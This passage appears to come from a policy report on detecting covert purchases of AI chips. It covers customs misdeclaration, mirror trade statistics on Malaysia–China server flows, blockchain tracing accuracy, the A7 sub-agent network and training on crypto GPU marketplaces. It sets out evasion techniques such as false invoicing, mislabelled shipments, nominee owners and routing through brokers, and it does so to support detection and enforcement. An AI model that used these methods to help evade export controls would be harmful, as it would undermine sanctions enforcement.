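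An investigator who knows about the $5 million payment can identify the bank from the wire and demand the file. If a whistleblower instead names a developer, finding out which American companies that person owns is much harder, because the information is spread across thousands of banks and there is no central ownership database to search.

If the developer used a different nominee for each of eight companies, the banks' records would show eight unrelated owners, and investigators could miss the connection even if they had every file. They might still identify the developer by tracing the deposits in all eight accounts back to a common source, since that doesn't depend on what anyone wrote on an ownership form.

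## Customs and trade records

When a server crosses a border, the exporter declares it to customs on the way out and the importer declares it again on arrival. Each declaration usually gives a description of the goods, a customs code, a value, a weight and the names of the sender and recipient. Banks and company registries don't normally hold these records, which investigators could use to learn what a payment bought. But traders fill in the declarations themselves, and criminals have long falsified them.

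### Moving money with a false invoice

Trade-based money laundering moves value by misstating the price, quantity, kind or destination of traded goods. Suppose a rack of eight AI servers is worth $2 million, or $250,000 per server, and the buyer and seller are working together. They could use the rack to move money in any of these ways:

| Method | Buyer pays | Value of goods sent | Value moved |
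|---|---|---|---|
| Over-invoicing | $3 million | $2 million | $1 million to the seller |
| Under-invoicing | $1.2 million | $2 million | $800,000 to the buyer |
| Multiple invoicing (two bills for one rack) | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million to the seller |
| Phantom shipment (no rack at all) | $2 million | Nothing | $2 million to the seller |
| False description (ordinary servers sold as AI servers) | $2 million | $200,000 | $1.8 million to the seller |

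With under-invoicing, the buyer collects the $800,000 by reselling the rack at full price. A bank or customs officer can look for over- and under-invoicing by comparing the invoice price with what other buyers pay for the same model. That doesn't help with a phantom shipment, because the price may be normal, so someone has to check whether any goods moved.

### Hiding where the servers go

A covert compute buyer usually wants the servers themselves and pays roughly what they cost. Paying $2 million for a $2 million rack doesn't secretly transfer any extra value, so a price check finds nothing, even if the buyer has lied about who will use the rack. In the Supermicro and Aperia cases, prosecutors allege lies about the end user, not about the price. A bank that relied on its usual price checks for AI servers could miss most covert purchases.

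Traders can falsely describe goods to hide them as well as to move money. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers intercepted 30 AI servers in the free trade zone of the country's main airport. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), the shipper had declared them as electric components and planned to send them on to another Asian country without the permit that Malaysia requires. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations. One of these involved a shipment of 72 servers that officers had seized in June. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that this shipment was labelled "computer components".

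A smuggler who falsely describes goods on a customs form must still declare their value. The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, which is unusually high for an electric component. A lower declared value would look more plausible but wouldn't match what the buyer paid. Fortune doesn't report what value the shipper declared or why officers inspected the shipment.

### Codes, weights and prices

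AI servers are valuable for their weight. An eight-chip H100 server weighs roughly 130 kilograms. At about the price in the Earthmade case ($281,000), it is worth about $2,200 per kilogram. The 1,250 servers in a 10,000 H100 cluster would weigh about 160 tonnes, or two loads for a large cargo plane. A smuggler can therefore move millions of dollars of hardware by getting only a few pallets past an inspector.

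Customs codes don't help much, because they identify a type of goods rather than a particular chip. Nvidia classifies its servers under code 8471.50, and accelerators sold separately typically fall under 8473.30, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. The broader heading 8471 also covers laptops, and even the full six-digit code mixes AI servers with ordinary ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent in a year. Taiwan's trade agency publishes these figures only by heading, so they don't show how much of the increase was AI hardware. A separate code for AI servers would help, but only when exporters used it honestly.

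The written description sometimes gives more detail. In earlier work with the *New York Times*, C4ADS found trade records of a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. Investigators can search descriptions for such terms, but they will find only the shippers who included them, whether through honesty or carelessness.

An inspector who has opened the crate can look up the server's model and check whether the declared value is plausible, because a handful of firms make most AI servers, in similar configurations. The inspector needs the exact model because values vary widely. At the exchange rate in the October case, the servers seized in June were worth about $179,000 each, less than half as much as the later ones. Price comparisons are less reliable on the black market, where Epoch AI estimates that chips may sell for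 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A bank that saw such a mark-up might mistake it for over-invoicing.

### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records

Exporting and importing countries each record the same trade, so analysts can compare the two sets of figures, a method called mirror statistics. If Malaysia records $100 million of server exports to China, China should record roughly $100 million of server imports from Malaysia. A large difference suggests that someone has misdeclared goods, although it can also come from differences in how the two countries count trade.

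Malaysia denied being a smuggling route in February 2025, when its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the country firmly followed export rules (WorldECR, *Malaysia denies chip smuggling claims, reaffirms export control commitments*, 2025). In March he said that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia introduced its permit requirement later that year.

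*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. The $3.2 billion difference is about 84 per cent of China's figure.

The American export ban gives smugglers a reason to deceive officials in Malaysia but not in China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Importers may therefore declare the servers truthfully when they reach China, which would put them in Chinese trade statistics. Mirror statistics work best when a trader lies to only one government, so they would become less useful if China also restricted the chips, as it has already done for the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules.

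At the prices in the first section, $3.2 billion would buy 85,000 to 181,000 H100e of AI hardware. That is 13 to 27 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Malaysia would then be a major route, though this assumes that all the missing money paid for smuggled AI servers.

### Could the gap be innocent?

Differences in valuation are too small to explain the gap. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, while export figures usually don't. If freight and insurance added 10 per cent, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $0.66 billion. Even if middlemen doubled the price, as happened with the Zhou servers, Malaysia's figure would rise only to $1.2 billion, leaving $2.6 billion missing. Shipments that left in one year and arrived in the next can't account for much either, since the figures cover two full years.

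Country-of-origin rules are a much better explanation for gaps between countries' trade records. Statisticians usually attribute imports to the country that made the goods, but exports to the last known destination. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which resells it to a company in China. Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia, so their records disagree even though everyone reported accurately.

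Malaysia does make servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in 2023 in Johor, the southern state next to Singapore. By the end of 2024, Supermicro had begun shipping from new capacity there, which can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. At $2 million per rack, $3.2 billion would buy 1,600 racks, or about ten days of Supermicro's output at full capacity. Many of its racks probably cost much less, but the factories are large enough to account for the gap.

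The trade itself would be innocent only if the servers also contained chips that China could legally buy, which is possible for part of the period. Epoch AI estimates that China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American restriction of April 2025. The whole gap could be explained if Malaysian factories put less than a fifth of those chips into servers and shipped them through a third country, but nobody has shown that this happened.

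Monthly figures would help to test this. A gap caused by H20 servers should have shrunk after the April 2025 restriction, while one caused by smuggling might have grown, because the restriction gave smugglers more business. Analysts could also check whether Malaysia recorded enough server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong to account for the missing trade.

Re-exports are harder to interpret. If a smuggler sends a Taiwanese server through Malaysia, China should record Taiwan as the origin, so the server would not add to the gap unless the importer gave Malaysia as the origin or Chinese officials recorded the country it was shipped from instead. The gap could therefore leave out a lot of smuggling through Malaysia.

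Trade statistics can also be a poor guide to whose chipmaking technology is being traded, because American toolmakers have factories in Southeast Asia. China's imports of chipmaking machines from Malaysia and Singapore overtook those from the United States in 2025, but American companies remained a vital source, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

The two governments might also have used different codes for the same servers. If Malaysian exporters declared them as components, Malaysia's figures for components should be too high by a similar amount. Some of the difference in coding could be an honest disagreement about whether a partly assembled server counts as a computer or a part, but the seizures at the airport show that some of it is deliberate. Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not enter Malaysia's export statistics under any code.

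The gap is good evidence that many servers reached China by routes missing from Malaysia's direct export records, but weaker evidence that smugglers moved $3 billion of AI chips, because Malaysian-made servers sold through other countries could account for much of it. The comparison also covers only Malaysian and Chinese records, so it would miss trades like the one in WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, which describes a Chinese reseller that offered to ship Nvidia servers from Malaysia to Russia.

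### Individual shipments and Chinese contracts

To identify the companies involved, investigators need records of individual shipments, which some countries release and data firms sell, because national totals don't name companies. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) used such records to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. One route ran through Vietnam and involved a company there with almost the same name as the Chinese recipient.

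A larger C4ADS study, published in September 2026, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. The average was $268,000, roughly the price of one AI server.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) also examines Chinese procurement contracts, which identify the buyer after the chips have arrived. Between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. These chips were often part of large orders covering many products and suppliers. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales.

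One contract was to supply four A100s to a state-owned telecommunications institute, which said it needed them for a "communications management platform". The contract lists the chip, while a payment record would probably show only the total paid to the reseller.

Chinese contracts for restricted Nvidia chips are easy to find. Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and identified 374 organisations involved in buying the chips. Many of the notices named Nvidia products and appeared on official military procurement sites. The buyers evidently saw little need to hide these purchases from the Chinese public, but they might hide purchases for a secret cluster.

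These cases are a tiny part of the trade. At $17,700 to $37,500 per H100e, the 50 shipments would contain about 360 to 760 H100e, or roughly 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of the estimated total. Even if all 56 university chips were H100s, they would make up only about one in 12,000 of that total. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. The sample is also a poor guide to serious concealment, because it misses smugglers who declare servers as electric components or use countries whose shipment records are private.

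### Matching payments with shipments

An investigator with both payment and customs records can compare them. If a company pays $12.2 million to a server maker's distributor but declares $500,000 of electric components, the difference is obvious. If the price is normal, the investigator can still check whether the company that paid is the recipient named on the customs form. Neither test requires a customs code that identifies AI chips.

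Since 2004, the United States has exchanged customs data with partner countries through offices called trade transparency units. Analysts compare an export declaration with the matching import declaration and look for differences in price, quantity or description. The American unit's software can also search financial reports, including suspicious activity reports. Colombia was the first partner, and most later partners were also in Latin America, where the main concern was drug money, whereas the chip routes run mostly through Southeast Asia.

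It is unclear how well these units work. GAO reported in 2020 that the agency running the programme had no strategy for making it more effective and no framework for measuring its results. The units were designed mainly to find value moving through false invoices, so analysts tracking AI servers would need to change their tests and focus more on who paid and where the goods went.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that an auditor trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to their final sites. For each chip, the auditor would compare the export licence, invoice, purchase order and end-user statement, then check them against the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving records. BIS already has the authority to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically it does so.

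The paper rates the method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents, and following chips through foreign resellers would require access to those firms' records. According to the paper, the method would therefore work mainly against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. The paper's list of documents includes invoices but not bank records. Adding bank records would make forgery harder, because a smuggler can't alter a bank's record of who paid as easily as they can print a false invoice.

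Limited access is another obstacle. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs agency can see American export filings, but the public can't, and outside auditors would need special arrangements. A financial intelligence unit may be able to request a customs declaration, but it must first suspect the related payment.

Even with full access, matching payments to shipments is difficult because a wire transfer doesn't normally carry a customs declaration number. Suppose Earthmade had paid for its $7.6 million order with a 30 per cent deposit and a later payment for the rest, and the servers had travelled in three equal lots. The bank would have recorded payments of $2.28 million and $5.32 million, while customs would have recorded three shipments of about $2.53 million each. No payment would match a shipment, even if every record were accurate. Related companies may also settle many invoices with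 one payment, and the two databases may spell a firm's name differently.

Serial numbers would be a more reliable link. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced AI servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it had sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Dunya News' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte identified the customer from its own sales records, which it could not have done from trade statistics. But it announced this about a year after the shipments, when the servers had already turned up in China. If exporters had to put serial numbers on both invoices and customs forms, investigators could trace servers to buyers sooner. Serial-number stickers can be moved between machines, however, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did.

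Customs data would be less useful against a company that imports servers honestly and then trains a model in secret, because its payments and declarations would agree. A government could instead compare server imports with a register of declared clusters and ask importers to account for the difference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that already uses customs and production data to estimate which countries AI chips end up in. It attributes 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But in a country with a million H100e, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would be 1 per cent of the total, well within the likely error of such an estimate. Finding it would require import records for individual companies, and those records would not list a company as the importer if it bought its servers from a domestic distributor.

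## Cryptocurrency payments and blockchain tracing

People can send cryptocurrency without a bank, so a covert buyer might use it to keep a purchase out of bank records. Most cryptocurrency payments stay on a public record permanently, however, and police have used that record to catch thieves years after the theft. But a covert server purchase has no victim to report it, so investigators may not know where on the record to start looking.

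### From a wallet to a server reseller

A blockchain is a record of transactions that is copied across many computers and is very hard to alter. Bitcoin's blockchain shows the time and amount of every payment and the addresses that sent and received it. An address is a string of letters and numbers, and anyone can create thousands of them with software called a wallet. The blockchain doesn't show who owns an address or what a payment was for.

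Suppose a front company buys an AI server from a reseller for $300,000 when a bitcoin is worth $100,000, so the price is 3 bitcoin. The company has received one payment of 2 bitcoin at address A and another of 1.7 at address B. A wallet has to spend each payment it has received in full, just as a shopper has to hand over a whole banknote, so it spends both in one transaction. It sends 3 bitcoin to address C and returns 0.69987655 bitcoin to a new address, D, as change. The remaining 0.00012345 bitcoin is the transaction fee.

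An analyst looking only at the blockchain can work out most of this. A and B probably have the same owner, because whoever made the payment needed the secret keys to both. This inference is called the common-spending test. The analyst then works out whether C or D received the change. C received a round number, which looks like a price. If the 0.69987655 bitcoin sent to D had been the price, the wallet could have paid it from A or B alone. The analyst therefore treats D as the change address and adds it to the buyer's group of addresses. If the company later spends from D and another address, E, in the same payment, the analyst adds E to the group too.

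Next, the analyst needs a name for each group. According to *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), a law firm's article on a leading case, tracing software takes names from court documents, leaked data and exchanges (companies that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money). Investigators can also pay a service and see which addresses it uses.

If C belongs to an exchange where the reseller has an account, police can require the exchange to identify the reseller. They can then ask the reseller for the invoice, which is the first document in the trail that mentions a server. They can also follow A and B back to the exchange where the front company bought its bitcoin. That exchange should know the company's name, but it may not know which developer the company is buying for.

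### How often tracing goes wrong

*Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) rates common spending as the safest and most effective method of grouping addresses. The method fails when unrelated people deliberately combine their payments in one transaction, because the software treats them as one owner. It is hard to evaluate because researchers need to know who really owns a large number of addresses. One of the few suitable datasets, covering 37,585 wallets, came from a flaw in some wallet software.

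Change is harder to identify. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) measured many tests on transactions for which the researchers already knew the right answer. Four of them show the range:

| Test for change | Change addresses it found | Other addresses it wrongly labelled as change |
|---|---|---|
| The other address received a round amount (loosest version) | 46.7% | 1.2% |
| The other address received a round amount (strictest version) | 10.7% | 0.1% |
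| The wallet would have spent too many coins for any other reading | 30.6% | 2.6% |
| The owner's next transaction has the same number of recipients | 28.3% | 12.9% |

In a transaction with one payment and one change address, about one in 40 of the first test's identifications would be wrong. Investigators often follow change through many transactions. If the errors were independent, an analyst who relied on this test for ten steps would have a 22 per cent chance of making at least one wrong identification.

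One wrong link can also merge two people's entire groups of addresses. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) suggests that such links probably produced the implausibly large groups it found on Cardano, a smaller blockchain, but it gives no measured error rate. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) avoided the problem by using only common spending and filtering out joint transactions. Starting from addresses in known frauds, it still linked 1,563 addresses to fake trading schemes.

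Police mostly use commercial software, which combines these tests with the seller's own data. The best independent check is *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025), which compared labels from the market leader, Chainalysis, with records from three illegal services that police had seized. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of Chainalysis's attributions were wrong, but its accuracy as a lower bound ranged from about 25 to 95 per cent, depending on the service and the measure. Investigators can therefore put a lot of trust in a label, but an unlabelled address isn't necessarily innocent. After adding a second company's data, the paper warned that the results were difficult to generalise.

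Courts have accepted weaker evidence. In March 2024, an American jury convicted Roman Sterlingov of conspiring to launder money through Bitcoin Fog, a service for disguising bitcoin payments. His lawyers had challenged Reactor, the Chainalysis software that linked more than 900,000 addresses to the service. At a 2023 hearing, a head of investigations at Chainalysis testified that she knew of no scientific evidence that the software was accurate (CoinDesk, *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works*, 2023).

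Prosecutors later produced an accuracy figure of 99.9146 per cent, or about one error in 1,170 addresses. It came from a cooperating defendant who had checked addresses that Reactor had grouped, so it probably doesn't show how many the software missed. The judge acknowledged that Reactor had no compiled error rate and had not been peer reviewed. He admitted the evidence anyway, partly because exchange records and manual tracing had repeatedly confirmed Reactor's results. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

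Mastercard, which had bought a rival of Chainalysis, withdrew an employee's testimony for the defence because the tracing data behind it was "unverifiable and unauditable", Fortune (2024) reported. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test*, official notes to the federal evidence rules say judges should receive an estimate of a method's error rate where possible. For Reactor, the Delft results on three seized services are about the closest public evidence to such an estimate.

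Bitcoin results don't fully apply to stablecoins, which are tokens that an issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Many run on blockchains such as Ethereum and Tron, where an address works more like a bank account. A $300,000 stablecoin payment there normally comes from one address and leaves no change, so neither grouping test in the server example would help. Analysts have to rely more on labels, timing and amounts.

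### What hides the trail and what preserves it

Mixers such as Bitcoin Fog pool many users' coins and pay out different ones to break the link between sender and receiver. Bridges move value from one blockchain to another, so an analyst has to match a deposit on the first with a withdrawal on the second. Privacy coins hide addresses and amounts on the blockchain. Unlicensed brokers swap cryptocurrency for cash or bank transfers in private deals, often without keeping customer records that police could demand.

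Bridges now seem to matter more than mixers, at least for laundering stolen funds. Global Ledger (2026), a tracing company, found that thieves sent $2.01 billion through bridges in 2025. That was nearly half of all stolen funds in its data and more than three times the amount that went through mixers and privacy tools.

Analysts can sometimes trace payments through a mixer. American postal investigators traced payments through a commercial mixing service when they investigated Wall Street Market, a site for illegal goods. Seized user data also showed that a suspect had used the same encryption key on an earlier market, according to *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023).

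Investigators can also wait for better tools or for a thief's mistake, because the blockchain record is permanent. In 2016 someone stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. Police arrested a New York couple in February 2022 after seizing roughly 95,000 of the coins, by then worth $3.6 billion, and later seized about $475 million more. Both pleaded guilty to money laundering in 2023, The Hacker News reported. A developer who had paid for a cluster in 2016 would have had more than five years to use it before a similar investigation led to an arrest.

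Tracing money doesn't guarantee its recovery. North Korea stole $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. By that June, authorities and companies had recovered only 3.8 per cent, or about $55 million, according to *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks*, Comsure's summary of a FATF report.

Stablecoins give the authorities one advantage over bitcoin, because their issuers can usually freeze tokens at a particular address. A freeze could stop a chip broker from cashing out a payment. But somebody first has to tell the issuer which address to freeze, and the broker can swap the tokens for another currency in the meantime.

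Governments can also cut off the businesses where people cash out. Huione, a Cambodian financial group, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts, according to FATF (2026). The United States has moved to cut it off from American banks. In June 2026, FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026) proposed extending the restrictions to a company called H-Pay and to any "successor entity", which suggests officials expect such businesses to reopen under new names.

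In the United States, FinCEN has barred transfers involving the exchange MEXC Global, but it has also withdrawn two proposals, one to treat mixing as a special laundering concern and another covering certain other cryptocurrency transactions.

### Passing on the sender's name

If the front company in the example sent bitcoin directly from one exchange to another, investigators might not need to group any addresses. Under the travel rule, a FATF standard, the sending exchange must give the receiving exchange details of both the sender and the recipient when it makes the transfer, as banks already do with wires.

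By 2026, 91 of the 109 countries in FATF's survey (83 per cent) had passed laws to apply the rule to cryptocurrency, up from 85 of 117 (73 per cent) a year earlier. The percentage rose partly because the comparison included fewer countries.

Enforcement lags well behind legislation. Of the 91 countries with a law, 55 (60 per cent, not "almost half" as FATF's summary says) had not yet issued findings or taken any other supervisory action over the rule. The other 36, a third of all countries surveyed, had some record of applying it. FATF notes that many of the laws are new and that some supervisors may be working with exchanges informally.

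A buyer can also avoid exchanges that follow the rule. Only 39 of 114 countries with licensing requirements extend them to some exchanges based abroad. People who send cryptocurrency directly between wallets they control themselves don't use an exchange, so no company passes on their names. Even where the rule works perfectly, an exchange would not learn that the payment was for servers, just as a bank handling a wire would not.

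### How much illicit money moves this way

Estimates of criminal cryptocurrency payments come mostly from companies that sell tracing tools. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, largely because the company had identified more criminal addresses. Chainalysis expected its 2024 total to eventually pass $51 billion. TRM Labs, a competitor, estimated at least $45 billion for 2024, according to Flare's *From Dirty Crypto to Clean Money* (2025). The totals are close, but the companies may be counting different things. Comsure's summary of FATF's report gives $51 billion for fraud and scams alone.

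Blockchain-tracing companies have a commercial reason to make cryptocurrency crime look like a large problem. US agencies pay them millions of dollars a year (Deuber, Ronge and Rückert, 2022), and Chainalysis had raised $536.6 million from investors by 2023. The companies' totals for criminal transactions may still be too low, because they can count only addresses that somebody has linked to crime. They would miss a developer who bought bitcoin legally and spent it on servers.

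Clean money is a more serious obstacle to blockchain tracing than mixers. A typical investigation starts with an address that received stolen money or a ransom and follows the funds to an exchange. If a covert buyer's money is clean, investigators have no suspicious address to start from, and a $300,000 payment looks like any other on the blockchain.

### The A7 network

The A7 network, a Russian-linked payment business, shows how cryptocurrency and ordinary banking can work together. Ilan Shor, a convicted fraudster under American sanctions, runs the network, and the US Treasury says sanctioned people created it to evade sanctions. In August 2025 the Treasury sanctioned several A7 companies, including Old Vector, the issuer of a rouble-backed stablecoin. On 1 October 2026 it named the whole network a significant transnational criminal organisation. Much of the American action concerned the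 companies that give A7 access to banks, although The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) describes A7 as a cryptocurrency platform.

The Russia-linked payment network A7 moves money through companies it calls "sub-agents". These are shell companies outside Russia, according to Meduza's *U.S. designates Russia-linked sanctions-evasion payment network A7 a ‘significant transnational criminal organization’* (2026). MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* reports that there are hundreds of them, and that they make payments without the Russian customer appearing anywhere in the chain. A bank sees one trading company paying another for what looks like an ordinary purchase. FinCEN has proposed banning transfers that involve the sub-agents and has sent banks an alert to help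 them recognise these payments.

By January 2026 A7 claimed to have handled $91.5 billion, equal to about 13 per cent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. According to the Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026), FinCEN traced more than $17 billion through sub-agents between January 2025 and June 2026. A7 had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but FinCEN probably didn't find every sub-agent, and the two figures cover different periods.

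FinCEN's figure works out at about $940 million a month. At that rate, less than six days of A7's payments would cover the $177 million needed for the hardware in a 10,000 H100e cluster (at the lowest price in the first section). A network of this size could therefore pay for a large server order without an obvious jump in volume. The Treasury says that "procurement actors" used the sub-agents, but it doesn't say whether any of these actors bought AI chips.

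### Why a server maker still gets a bank transfer

It is unclear whether any chip smuggler has used cryptocurrency. Prosecutors described wire transfers from China in the Tampa and Houston cases but did not announce how the customers paid in the Supermicro case. The closest evidence is from FATF, whose conversations with companies indicate that sanctions evaders can use stablecoins and private brokers to buy weapons, drone components and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). FATF gives no amounts for these purchases.

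Cryptocurrency is a poor way to pay a server maker directly. The maker has to pay Nvidia, its other suppliers, its staff and its taxes in ordinary money, so someone would have to convert at least $177 million in cryptocurrency. If the maker converted it, its exchange, bank and auditors would all ask about the customer. Front companies are set up to avoid attention, and offering a nine-figure sum in stablecoins would attract it.

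The buyer is more likely to convert the money before it reaches the server maker. For example, a developer could send stablecoins to a broker, whose trading company then pays the maker by wire. The maker's bank wouldn't see the developer, but it could still question the wire. If the trading company isn't the declared user of the servers, the payment would also match the third-party red flag that Morrison Foerster recommends to banks. A7's structure supports the view that buyers would convert first, since even a network with its own stablecoin needed hundreds of companies to reach the banking system.

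Middlemen such as brokers, nominee directors and the people who repack servers can take cryptocurrency more easily, because they don't have to answer to a listed company's auditors and each needs a much smaller payment. The total could still be large. In a deal like the Zhou one, where the price roughly doubled on resale, the buyer could pay the manufacturer's price through a bank and the other $53 million in cryptocurrency. The bank would then see a normal price, with no mark-up to question.

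Those payments could become useful evidence after an arrest. If police seized a broker's phone and found his wallet, they would have a starting address for tracing, which they otherwise lack when the money has no criminal origin. They could trace his fees back to the payer's wallet and look for other people it had paid, including brokers who worked for different front companies. A developer that rents computing power avoids most of this risk, because it needs no smugglers and some rental marketplaces accept cryptocurrency directly.

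## Renting computing power on cryptocurrency marketplaces

Akash and io.net are online marketplaces where owners of AI chips rent them to strangers for cryptocurrency. A developer could use these marketplaces to train a model without ordering servers or paying through a bank. But they have few high-end chips, and training a large model on machines scattered around the world is difficult.

### How a rental works

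Anyone with suitable machines can become a host on Akash. A customer uses a cryptocurrency wallet to post an order, which might ask for eight H100s and state the highest price the customer will pay. Hosts bid for the order and the customer picks one. The customer puts down a deposit, and software on Akash's blockchain pays the host from it in small instalments while the job runs. Customers have usually paid in Akash's own token, AKT, or in a stablecoin.

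io.net works more like an ordinary cloud company. Hosts connect their machines to its platform, and a customer chooses the type, number and location of the chips. Customers can pay by card or in cryptocurrency, including io.net's own token.

Akash doesn't ask for a name or passport from customers who pay from a wallet. Hosts get more scrutiny, since auditors can vouch for their machines and customers can refuse hosts that no auditor has approved.

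Akash's public ledger shows which chips a customer asked for, which a wire transfer doesn't. It also records the price, the dates, and the wallet addresses of the customer and host. An investigator could therefore list every wallet that had rented H100s and add up the hours each one bought. The ledger doesn't show the customer's name. It also doesn't show what the job did, because the customer sends the program directly to the host. If a developer used several wallets, the investigator would have to link them by blockchain tracing. io.net keeps more of the job details in its own records, so investigators would have to ask the company for them.

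### Advertised chips and real ones

Some marketplaces reward hosts with tokens just for being connected, which gives people a reason to register fake machines. In April 2024 the number of GPUs connected to io.net fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000 after a security update meant to block them. The company said that some of the missing machines belonged to genuine hosts who hadn't installed the update, so the fall doesn't show how many were fake. Customers couldn't have rented 600,000 chips, though, and many of the real ones were consumer graphics cards, which are poor substitutes for H100s.

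Akash's own statistics for 2024 and 2025 showed a total of hundreds of GPUs across all types. These numbers are more believable because the ledger records each lease, although a host could still misdescribe its chips or rent them to itself. Nobody seems to have published an independent count of the H100s on either marketplace in late 2026. Based on the older figures, a customer could probably find 16 H100s, which is two servers, but nowhere near 10,000.

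### Training over ordinary internet connections

When several sites train a model together in the usual way, each has a full copy of the model, and they combine their changes after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), one set of changes is about 144 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 19 minutes, during which the chips may sit idle.

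Researchers have reduced this problem by letting each site take many steps between exchanges. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports that experiments in 2023 and 2024 cut communication about 500-fold with little loss of quality. In the example above, that would reduce the 19 minutes to an average of just over two seconds per step. But those experiments used models of at most about a billion parameters and only four sites with eight chips each.

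Later runs were much larger. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text) by machines on three continents. In March 2026 another group reported Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join that run, and a blockchain system handled participation.

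The next table compares these runs with the draft treaty's limit and with the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It uses a standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token and the draft treaty's estimate of an H100's speed. It assumes a rental price of $2.50 per H100 per hour.

| Training run or limit | Operations | H100-days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
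| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 700 | $42,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5,600 | $330,000 |
| Draft treaty's training limit | 10^24 | 11,700 | $700,000 |
| 2023 US reporting threshold | 10^26 | 1.17 million | $70 million |

Chips rarely run at the speed the treaty's drafters assumed, so real costs could easily be two or three times higher. Covenant-72B still used about half the computing the draft treaty allows, so internet training is already close to the limit such an agreement would set. Internet training is much further from the frontier, because Covenant-72B used less than 0.5% of the 2023 reporting threshold and developers have since trained models well above it.

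If a marketplace could supply 500 H100s at once, which is probably more than Akash could, and slow connections cost no time, the chips would reach the draft treaty's limit in about 23 days but would need more than six years to reach 10^26 operations. The shortage of chips currently seems to be a bigger obstacle to frontier training than the slow connections.

A larger marketplace would still leave the developer with unreliable hosts. If a run used 1,250 servers and each failed once a month, one would drop out about every 35 minutes. Newer training methods can continue without a missing site, but the developer would also have to check the results that hosts send back, because a dishonest host might falsify them.

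Hosts could also steal the model. A host may be able to copy the model's weights (its trained parameters) from memory, and the usual method puts a full set at every site. Some recent Nvidia chips can encrypt data while they work on it, but the developer would have to find hosts that offered this and check that it was switched on. Splitting the model so that no host had all of it would require much more communication. A company that had spent $70 million on a secret model would probably not want hundreds of unknown hosts to have copies.

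Smaller jobs are much more practical. One server with eight H100s can run a 70-billion-parameter model, or fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular purpose). Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, suits scattered machines because each machine can work on its own attempts. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, starting from an existing open model.

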